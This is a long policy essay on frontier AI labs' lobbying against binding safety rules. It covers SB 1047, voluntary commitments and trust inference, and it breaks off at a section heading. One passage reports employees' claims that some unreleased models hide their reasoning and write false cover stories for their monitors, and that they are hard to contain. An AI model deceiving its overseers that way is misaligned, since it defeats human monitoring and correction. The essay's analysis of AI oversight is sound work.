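# Frontier AI companies' lobbying against binding rules, and what it shows about trusting them with catastrophic risk

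## The claim that AI companies can manage catastrophic risk themselves

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several of these companies have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the companies have publicly promised to prevent one. Many of them have also worked to stop, weaken or override laws that would make such promises legally binding. Lawmakers usually define catastrophic risk by a threshold of deaths, injuries or financial damage. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set the threshold at a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage.

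*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), written while SB 1047 was before the legislature, contrasts the industry's warnings about AI with its response to the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", yet in mid-August 2024 no major AI company supported SB 1047. OpenAI's stated reason was that serious AI risks are a matter for the federal government. A company can consistently want regulation and oppose a particular bill, since bills can be badly drafted or come from the wrong legislature. But whenever such a bill fails, the companies keep control of the decisions it would have governed, so it matters whether they are fit to make them.

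Binding regulation means legal duties that a state can enforce through fines, lawsuits or orders. Without it, labs have self-custody, meaning each decides for itself how to assess and control the catastrophic risks of its models.

### The case in the labs' own terms

Lab leaders rarely argue outright that their companies should manage catastrophic risk themselves, and most of those who make parts of that case also say they want some regulation. The case, pieced together from testimony, essays and policy documents, rests on three claims: that the labs understand the risk best, that they have published rules for handling it, and that they will slow down or accept oversight when the danger calls for it.

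The claim that AI companies understand their models better than outsiders do is hard to dispute on the facts. Altman told senators in May 2023 that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing. He also argued that developers learn to make stronger systems safe by releasing weak ones early. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it. If he is right, outsiders start at a disadvantage.

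Still, expertise is a reason for the lab to run the tests, but it does not settle who should have the last word on the results. The lab's commercial stake counts against giving it that role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made this argument against Amodei in September 2026, when Anthropic led the commercial race and was preparing to go public. The concern applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

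The published rules are safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented it as part of the company's record of keeping its commitments. A framework usefully gives outsiders something to hold a company to, but the company writes the thresholds and can rewrite them. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish these documents, and CIO Dive reported in 2026 that OpenAI had written its governance framework to fit that law's definitions. Companies still largely choose their own thresholds.

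The labs said more about slowing down in the autumn of 2026 than in all the years before. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and according to Karpf, both Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent SpaceX, responded favorably. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree on ceilings, measured partly by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text), and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki warned that AI might begin to speed up its own development as early as 2027. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story,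 he did not name a first ceiling or a starting date.

So far these are mostly statements about future conduct. A lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, which is presumably why Pachocki asked for a limit on everyone. That is a fair reason, but it weakens the case for companies managing the risk themselves, because a shared limit needs some way of holding every company to it, including the ones that change their minds.

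### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023 is the clearest request for outside control that the head of a frontier lab has made to Congress. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman proposed three reforms when Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics. First, Congress should create an agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can revoke the license. Second, Congress should set safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. Third, Congress should require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

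He was also fairly precise about scope. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to write, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source researchers would be exempt. He meant the license for the much more powerful systems he expected later and did not think the models of 2023 needed it. Christina Montgomery of IBM, sitting beside him, opposed a new agency, so the frontier lab was asking for more regulation than the older company.

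A witness's recommendation has no legal force, and Altman later reversed this one. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press's summary. Asked about having the federal standards institute NIST set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Fortune (2025) called the testimony very different from his 2023 appearance. Altman may sincerely have changed his mind, and the later hearing was about competition with China, which invites a different emphasis. Either way, OpenAI gave up nothing by making the request in 2023 and faced no penalty for withdrawing it.

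The companies jointly made voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law enforces. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set at the White House on 21 July 2023, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Five of the eight promises bear on catastrophic risk. The companies said they would have insiders and outsiders attack the models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard the model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), reward people who report flaws, and publish each major model's capabilities and limits.

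The Biden administration described the companies' commitments as a stopgap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release. A company could therefore run every test, find something alarming, and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

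In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well the 16 companies that had signed by then had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for guarding model weights was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero.

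The six frontier labs in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Also, a zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. So the study measures disclosure better than it measures conduct. Wang and colleagues' more basic complaint was that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept them.

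The second set of commitments came at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where 16 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This gives a bad test result a stated consequence, which the 2023 promises lacked.

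But each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments came with a penalty or an authority that could order a company to comply. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led a scientific report for the summit, welcomed the Seoul text but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such commitments. At the previous summit, at Bletchley in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them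 had yet to give the UK's safety institute that access.

### What custody involves now

In 2023 the most important decision was whether to release a model. By late 2026 much of the risk comes from models that the public has never used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources say that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be safely released. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

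Some staff think the problem can be fixed, some would keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others say the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

The sources are anonymous, and people who take a worry to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. Mills gives no figure for how many employees share their view. But in the replies she quotes, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. That delay is a small piece of behavioral evidence for the labs' third claim, though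 only Anthropic knows how much it gave up by waiting.

Anthropic's remark about internal models also points to a gap in the companies' 2023 commitments, whose promises on red-teaming and public reporting covered only major public releases. Those promises don't apply to a model used only by a lab's own staff and software agents, although the promise to guard unreleased weights does. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to such models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Seoul commitments do cover models in development, but they leave company executives to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold of intolerable risk, and some of those executives' own employees distrust their judgment.

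### The tools a law can use

Laws on frontier AI use a fairly small set of tools, which differ in how much of the decision they leave to the lab.

| Tool | What it does | Who decides whether a model goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company must publish its safety framework and reports on its models | The company |
| Incident reporting | The company must tell an authority about serious failures by a deadline | The company |
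| Audit | An independent evaluator, meaning an outside body, examines the lab's models or safety practices | The company, with an outsider's findings on record |
| Liability | Victims or the state can sue over harm | The company, which may have to pay afterwards |
| Licensing | The company needs permission to train or release a model, and can lose it | A regulator |
| Power to block | An agency or court can order the company to halt a model | The agency or court |

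Strictly speaking, only licensing and blocking stop companies from managing the risk themselves. The other measures leave the decision with the company but change the consequences it can expect, which may be enough if the penalties are large and the information is good. Liability has a particular weakness because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Senator Lindsey Graham compared liability at the 2023 hearing to suing the maker of a faulty ladder, but a ladder maker can usually pay for the injury.

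In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act that combines these tools. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws. Large developers would publish a framework that covers internal use as well as release. Developers would report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life were in imminent danger. Licensed auditors would see unredacted material and check the large developers every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, courts could issue injunctions, and employees who reported violations would be protected against retaliation. The audits matter for the labs' first claim because they would give people outside the labs access to what the labs know.

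The same draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This is preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. A federal law sets a "floor" if states may adopt stricter rules and a "ceiling" if they may not. A moratorium temporarily stops states from passing or enforcing AI laws, and it can come without any federal rules. A company that asks for "one national standard" could therefore be asking for more regulation or less, depending on what the standard contains and which state laws it displaces.

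### The routes by which companies influence laws

Public letters and testimony are the easiest evidence to use, because they have a name and a date. Paid lobbyists also meet legislators in private, and companies sometimes privately circulate draft bills or amendments that they would like lawmakers to adopt. The public usually learns of these drafts only if someone leaks them.

A trade association's position is weak evidence of what any single member wants, because the association lobbies for many members at once. Lovely reported that TechNet opposed SB 1047 while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to it. Anthropic, however, offered in its own letter to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Still, a member that stays silent benefits from the association's lobbying without having to defend it.

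Money for elections mostly goes through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies can donate to super PACs, and so can executives and investors as individuals, so a gift from an executive is not automatically an act of the company.

Critics of this activity often speak of regulatory capture, the process by which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Companies that support regulation face the charge as well as those that fight it. Amodei complained that Anthropic had been accused of it for advocating regulation, because critics suspected that a leading lab wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Since both opposing and supporting a law can look self-serving, a company's position on a bill is weak evidence of its motives unless one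 also considers what the company gave up by taking that position and what else could explain it.

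## How lobbying can be evidence about trustworthiness

Critics who hold the labs' lobbying against them usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A company that deserves trust with catastrophic risk would accept an outside check on promises it means to keep.
2. The lab resists such checks.
3. So the lab is less likely to deserve that trust.

Both premises have exceptions, and the conclusion leaves open how much less likely.

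### What the argument assumes

If a company already intends to test its models and hold back the dangerous ones, a law requiring this should add little beyond paperwork. The law would mainly remove the company's freedom to stop, and a company that fights hard for that freedom may expect to use it. An outside check would also help make up for missing internal ones. In other high-risk industries, internal auditors and executive risk officers help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

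At least one lab accepts much of this in its public statements. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that the rules should be set by "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone".

But a bill almost always goes beyond what a company has already promised. It adds deadlines, liability or an agency with discretion, and an honest company could fear that a regulator will misread a vague clause or keep requiring an outdated test. So the premise is strongest when a law closely matches the company's own commitments, and it weakens as the law's requirements go further beyond them.

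Whether a lab "resists such checks" is a factual question that is easy to get wrong. A lab can oppose a bill outright, ask for amendments, leave the lobbying to a trade association or say nothing. The check can also be partial. OpenAI's blueprint would make developers submit models before release to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center. As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. OpenAI is therefore asking for mandatory testing that leaves the release decision to developers, and neither "supports regulation" nor "resists it" describes that position well.

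### Inconsistent, unwilling to be bound, or unfit

People draw three different conclusions from lobbying and often slide from one to another.

The mildest conclusion that lobbying can support is that the lab is inconsistent. Altman's reversal on licensing is an example, and anyone can confirm it from the transcripts. Inconsistency doesn't prove much else, since a lab run by a hypocrite might still be careful.

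If a lab opposes many bills, that could show that it will not accept any binding rules, especially if some of the bills were mild. Opposition to a single bill is not enough, because the lab might have accepted a different one. A refusal to accept any binding rules matters even if the lab means well, because the public then depends entirely on the lab's own restraint.

A lab's fitness to handle a dangerous model depends on whether its tests find the danger, whether it guards the weights, and whether its executives hold the model back when a competitor is about to ship. Lobbying is only indirect evidence about these things. A company could welcome every safety law and still be bad at security. Inferring that a lab is unfit because it resists binding rules assumes that whatever makes it resist, such as a priority on speed or revenue, also shapes its decisions about models. That seems plausible,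 since the same executives ultimately answer for both, but it is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

Some critics don't need to treat lobbying as evidence about a lab's trustworthiness. Karpf's objection about commercial stakes applies to every lab, and on that view lobbying is a problem because it leaves the labs in charge of their own oversight. This position is probably easier to defend, but it doesn't help distinguish one lab from another, which requires knowing what each lab's conduct reveals.

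### How far one act of opposition should lower trust

Here, "trustworthy" means that a firm would keep its safety promises even when doing so became expensive. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a firm's conduct counts as evidence that it is untrustworthy. It is the probability of that conduct if the firm is untrustworthy, divided by the probability if the firm is trustworthy. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

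Suppose there are 100 trustworthy firms and 100 untrustworthy ones, and an observer can't tell which are which. A legislature considers a strict liability bill, under which a developer pays for serious harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Trustworthy firms have good reasons to dislike that, so suppose 60 of them oppose the bill, along with 90 of the untrustworthy firms. Of the 150 opponents, 60 are trustworthy, so when the observer learns that a firm opposes the bill, the probability that it is trustworthy falls from 50% to 40%.

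Now suppose the legislature considers a law that only restates what the firms have already promised, and 20 of the trustworthy firms and 70 of the untrustworthy ones oppose it. The trustworthy firms might do so because they dislike the enforcement agency. Only 20 of the 90 opponents are trustworthy, so the probability that a firm is trustworthy falls to 22% if it opposes the law.

| Illustrative bill | Trustworthy firms opposed | Untrustworthy firms opposed | Likelihood ratio of opposing | Trust if the firm opposes | Trust if the firm supports |
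|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Restates the firm's promises | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 22% | 73% |

The last column assumes that every firm takes a side.

More firms oppose the liability bill, but opposing it is much weaker evidence that a firm is untrustworthy. Public arguments about lobbying tend to ignore how trustworthy firms would act. It's easy to explain why a reckless company would fight a bill, but the explanation is worth little without considering how many careful companies would fight it too.

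An observer's conclusion also depends on how much they trusted the firm beforehand. After seeing it oppose the milder law, an observer who began at 80% trust would still be at 53%, and one who began at 20% would drop to about 7%, even if both read the evidence in exactly the same way.

If a firm opposes both bills and the two acts are independent, the ratios multiply to 5.25 (1.5 × 3.5), which puts trust at 16%. Independence means that, among firms of the same type, opposing one bill makes a firm no more likely to oppose the other. Acts by one policy team rarely meet that condition. A head of policy who uses the same outside lobbyists and follows a standing instruction to fight state AI bills could send ten letters that all reflect a single decision.

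In the extreme case, every firm that opposes the milder law also opposes the liability bill. Then 20% of trustworthy firms and 70% of untrustworthy ones oppose both, and the probability that the firm is trustworthy stays at 22%, so the second letter adds no evidence. Counting the bills a lab has opposed will therefore usually exaggerate the case against it. Acts from different years, or by different decision-makers, are closer to independent.

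### Costly signals

In the example, supporting the liability bill raises trust more than supporting the milder law does, because few untrustworthy firms would accept strict liability. Supporting the bill is therefore a costly signal, an act that reveals something about the actor because an actor of another type would lose too much by imitating it.

The idea comes from economics, and scholars of international relations use it to explain how a state can make a threat or promise believable when everyone knows it has a reason to bluff. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted such signals by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does later. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI, including private companies:

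- Sunk costs fall at the outset and the sender never gets them back. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing models.
- Tied hands cost nothing unless the sender breaks its word. A public commitment to test models is meant to work this way.
- Installment costs fall in the future whether or not anyone challenges the sender, as with verification that goes on for years.
- Reducible costs fall at the outset, but the sender can recover them by doing as it promised. CSET suggests investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

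A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it has consequences. The labs' commitments of 2023 and 2024 carried no penalty, so the labs gave up almost nothing by making them. A statute that restates the same promise and adds a fine makes it more expensive to break. Opposition to such a statute is therefore stronger evidence about a company's trustworthiness than opposition to a new and heavier duty.

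Quek also ran experiments on how believable people found each type of signal. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, not whether the sender was honest, and Quek designed the theory for states. Still, they are a reason not to be too impressed when a very rich company accepts a small expense.

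*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could assure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. It distinguishes costly signals, which only discourage the feared act, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible. For AI labs, a fine is a cost that a company may decide to pay, while a court's power to halt a model comes closer to foreclosure. A lab that accepts fines but opposes that power is therefore still keeping the most important decision, whether a model goes ahead, for itself.

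A costly signal can count strongly in a lab's favor without its absence counting strongly against the lab, because honest firms also face the cost and may sensibly decline to send it. In the example, supporting the liability bill multiplies the odds that a firm is trustworthy by four, while opposing it divides them by only one and a half.

### Why a well-meaning firm might want to be bound

A good firm may want a binding rule, not just tolerate it, because of the commitment problem. A lab may sincerely intend to pause if its model crosses a danger threshold, but it may also foresee that a rival will then be a few weeks behind and its investors will object. In that case the lab cannot fully rely on its own future decisions, and outsiders can rely on them even less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe the actor will follow through,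 and notes that credible commitments are most useful where trust is essential but hard to establish.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush out dangerous capabilities, and that the profit motive works against the labs' stated wish to put safety first. One remedy is an agreement that binds each party only if the others join. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses such agreements for future AI agents that run companies. These agents could commit not to build systems beyond certain capabilities without adequate safeguards, so long as others do the same. Pachocki's proposed industry-wide limits would work the same way. A law is the usual way to bind every firm, since a firm cannot opt out when competitive pressure rises.

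If a lab says that the race prevents it from slowing down, and then opposes a rule that would slow every competitor equally, it owes people a reason. There are a few decent ones. The rule may fail to reach foreign developers, or may bind careful firms while careless ones evade it. The lab may also believe that it is the most responsible company in the race and that any delay would let a worse one take the lead. Vipra and Korinek take seriously a version of this last argument, that a monopoly held by a responsible developer could be safer than breakneck competition. But every lab can believe this about itself, including labs that are wrong.

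The commitment problem also weakens the labs' case for policing themselves, since a lab under pressure may break even a sincere promise. An outside check would then be needed even if every lab were honest.

### Regulatory capture

The standard source for the suspicion that companies back regulation out of self-interest is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits the industry. People now identify his theory with the phrase "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it in the article.

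Stigler began from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. He argued that an industry gains more by getting the state to keep newcomers out than by getting cash from it, because the cash would attract newcomers who would take a share. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

Industries also use rules to restrict substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads specialized in long hauls that trucks did not threaten. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators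 cared about road damage, so the limits could have been set partly in the public interest.

Vipra and Korinek apply the theory to AI. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it burdens a large company less than a small one. When the heads of Google and OpenAI called for regulation in 2023, they could have helped cement their companies' lead, whatever they intended. Vipra and Korinek also report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. A company can thus ask for regulation while avoiding it, by steering the rules toward other businesses.

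The charge of regulatory capture does not fit every rule. Stigler accepted that some regulations are onerous for the industry, though he thought them exceptional. He also observed that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Several frontier AI bills also favor small developers by exempting them altogether. A rule that binds only a few very large companies would be a poor way to keep small rivals out, although it might discourage a mid-sized company from growing past the threshold.

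A rule can also benefit both incumbents and the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis to allow for this. Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective protects patients and favors large drug companies that can afford the trials. So showing that a lab would profit from a safety law doesn't settle whether the law is good.

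### Can a lab do anything right?

A lab seems open to criticism whether it lobbies against binding rules or supports them. During the fight over SB 1047, many opponents called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to capture their regulator. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that sided with the bill's supporters, noted that OpenAI, Meta and Google were in fact opposing it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that in October 2026 safety advocates were furious with Anthropic over a bill the company itself had proposed.

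Much of this criticism is fairer than it looks. People who saw a plot in SB 1047 mostly wanted less regulation, and those who blame labs for opposing bills mostly want more, so each group may be consistent even if labs hear from both. The advocates complained that Anthropic's bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and it is fair to judge a company's proposal by its contents.

Someone who would trust a lab less whether it opposed or supported a given bill is making a mistake, though, because they have made up their mind before learning the lab's position. If one position lowers trust, the opposite position has to raise it. In the example, 45% of firms oppose the law that restates their promises, and trust in them falls to 22%. The other 55% support it, and trust in them rises to 73%. The average, weighted by the share of firms in each group, is 50%, which is where the observer began.

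A lab's support for a rule can be very weak evidence that the lab is trustworthy. If the rule would barely burden the lab but badly hurt its rivals, trustworthy and untrustworthy labs would both back it, and the likelihood ratio would be close to one. Support can even count against a lab if the bill would give the largest companies control of their own regulator, but then a large company that opposed the bill should get credit. Evaluators should decide from the text of the bill how much support or opposition would count as evidence, and they should do so before the lab takes a position.

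### The principled case against a central regulator

Some people oppose a government AI regulator for reasons unrelated to any lab's profits. The more convincing their case is, the more we should expect trustworthy labs to oppose one too. Dean Ball has made the most developed version of this case. According to 80,000 Hours, he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team. He published his main paper on the subject more than a year before he took that job.

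Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that frontier AI needs governing. He even agrees that the companies' practices pose unusual risks to society. His objection is to giving the task to a single government agency, and he has several reasons:

- Capture needs no corruption. Regulators who know less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them.
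- AI firms are not the only ones who would try. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies all have income to protect, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.
- Government would hold a monopoly on regulating, and people rarely trust a monopoly to supply anything else of similar value.
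- Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may starve them of money. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has bipartisan support but lacks the funds to do its job properly.
- Labs need to share sensitive safety information, and they may not trust a body that could use it against them.

He proposes using private bodies instead of an agency. The government would authorize and oversee them. Developers could choose to join one and meet its standards in return for protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several bodies would compete, and the government would guard against them lowering their standards to attract developers.

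*On Private Governance*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, concedes that the approach requires some trust in the AI field to govern itself, and calls this "a risk worth taking". That trust is what is in dispute, so his argument can't establish it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* adds that under the leading versions of the scheme, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, giving the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurers assessing the risk have their own money at stake. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's overall vision but thinks it works only as long as companies develop AI under market incentives. If the most dangerous models stay inside the labs, as the employees who spoke to Axios described, that condition already looks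 doubtful.

Recent events give Ball's distrust of government some support. His June 2026 Hyperdimensional piece *What Should Be Done*, which disclaims any connection to OpenAI's views, argues that an executive order on voluntary testing has become a licensing system in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. This can be read as a warning about giving officials too much discretion, and arguably also about having no statute, since a law could have limited what those officials could do.

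In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) goes further than Ball and argues that new technologies rarely need new laws. He says that laws written for one technology tend to entrench the largest firms, and that the ordinary law of contracts, crimes and civil wrongs can already deal with most harm.

Both positions are principled, and both leave some check on the labs. Dickinson relies on courts and lawsuits. Ball would limit some lawsuits but supply certifiers in exchange, and he does not oppose every binding rule. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Ball suggested separate bills on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favor statutes that cover large AI developers as companies. A lab that took Dickinson's case against new statutes and Ball's case against liability,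 but left out what each would rely on instead, would end up with no outside check, which neither of them argues for.

If a company opposes a rule on principle, it should offer an alternative it would accept, and its objections should target the features that the principle condemns. Ball's reasoning easily explains why a trustworthy lab would oppose a powerful new agency, but it is a much weaker explanation for opposing a modest transparency law.

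### Four tests for a lab's record

Four questions can separate lobbying that is informative about a lab from lobbying that almost any company would do.

1. *Does the law go beyond the lab's own promises?* Opposition reveals most when the law only makes existing promises enforceable, and less as the law adds new duties. Penalties and outside enforcement are themselves an addition, so the comparison has to cover them as well as the duties.

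2. *Has the lab backed another binding rule that could pass?* A lab that opposes one bill and works for another is disputing the design. A lab that complains of a patchwork of state laws, for instance, can support a federal bill with real duties in it. The rule needs a text, a sponsor and some prospect of votes, because praising an ideal law that nobody has introduced costs nothing. The FRONTIER Act is one candidate. It reached the House in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft and would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

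3. *Do the lab's private and public positions match?* If a lab praises oversight in public and circulates weaker language in private, the private text is usually the better guide to what it wants, since the lab did not write it to impress the public. A draft can also be an opening offer, so the stronger evidence is what the lab refuses to give up in negotiation.

4. *What did the position cost the lab?* A reader of Hyperdimensional suggested that auditors look for what a lab "declined at cost", meaning gains that were open to it and that it gave up. A lab that merely meets a standard it wrote for itself leaves no such record. The same reader conceded that labs could game this measure too. For lobbying, the relevant costs are lost revenue, delay, angry investors and political enemies, set against whatever the lab stood to gain. If the rule would have hurt the lab's rivals more than the lab,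 its support may have cost it nothing at all.

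## Letters and testimony on California's SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, most of the large American AI developers took public positions on California's SB 1047, which makes their positions unusually easy to compare. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener had amended the bill heavily, so some objections that were fair in June no longer applied by the final vote.

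### What the bill required

In its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing power cost over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

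Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down promptly both the training run and every copy it controlled
- write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm", how the tests allowed for later modifications to the model, and when it would order a shutdown

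The developer would publish the protocol with sensitive details removed and show the attorney general the full version on request.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted largely on its own and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

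Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, a developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release the model or use it in these ways if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. That ban covered use inside the company, so it would have applied to the unreleased models that the White House commitments on testing and reporting left out.

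The bill also required an independent auditor to examine each developer every year from 2026, with access to unredacted documents. A senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Employees and contractors could tell the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a model they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law, and the developer could not retaliate.

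The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, the penalty for a first violation would be at most about $10 million, which a large lab could easily afford. But the attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

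*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need an agency's permission before training a model.

### What the summer amendments changed

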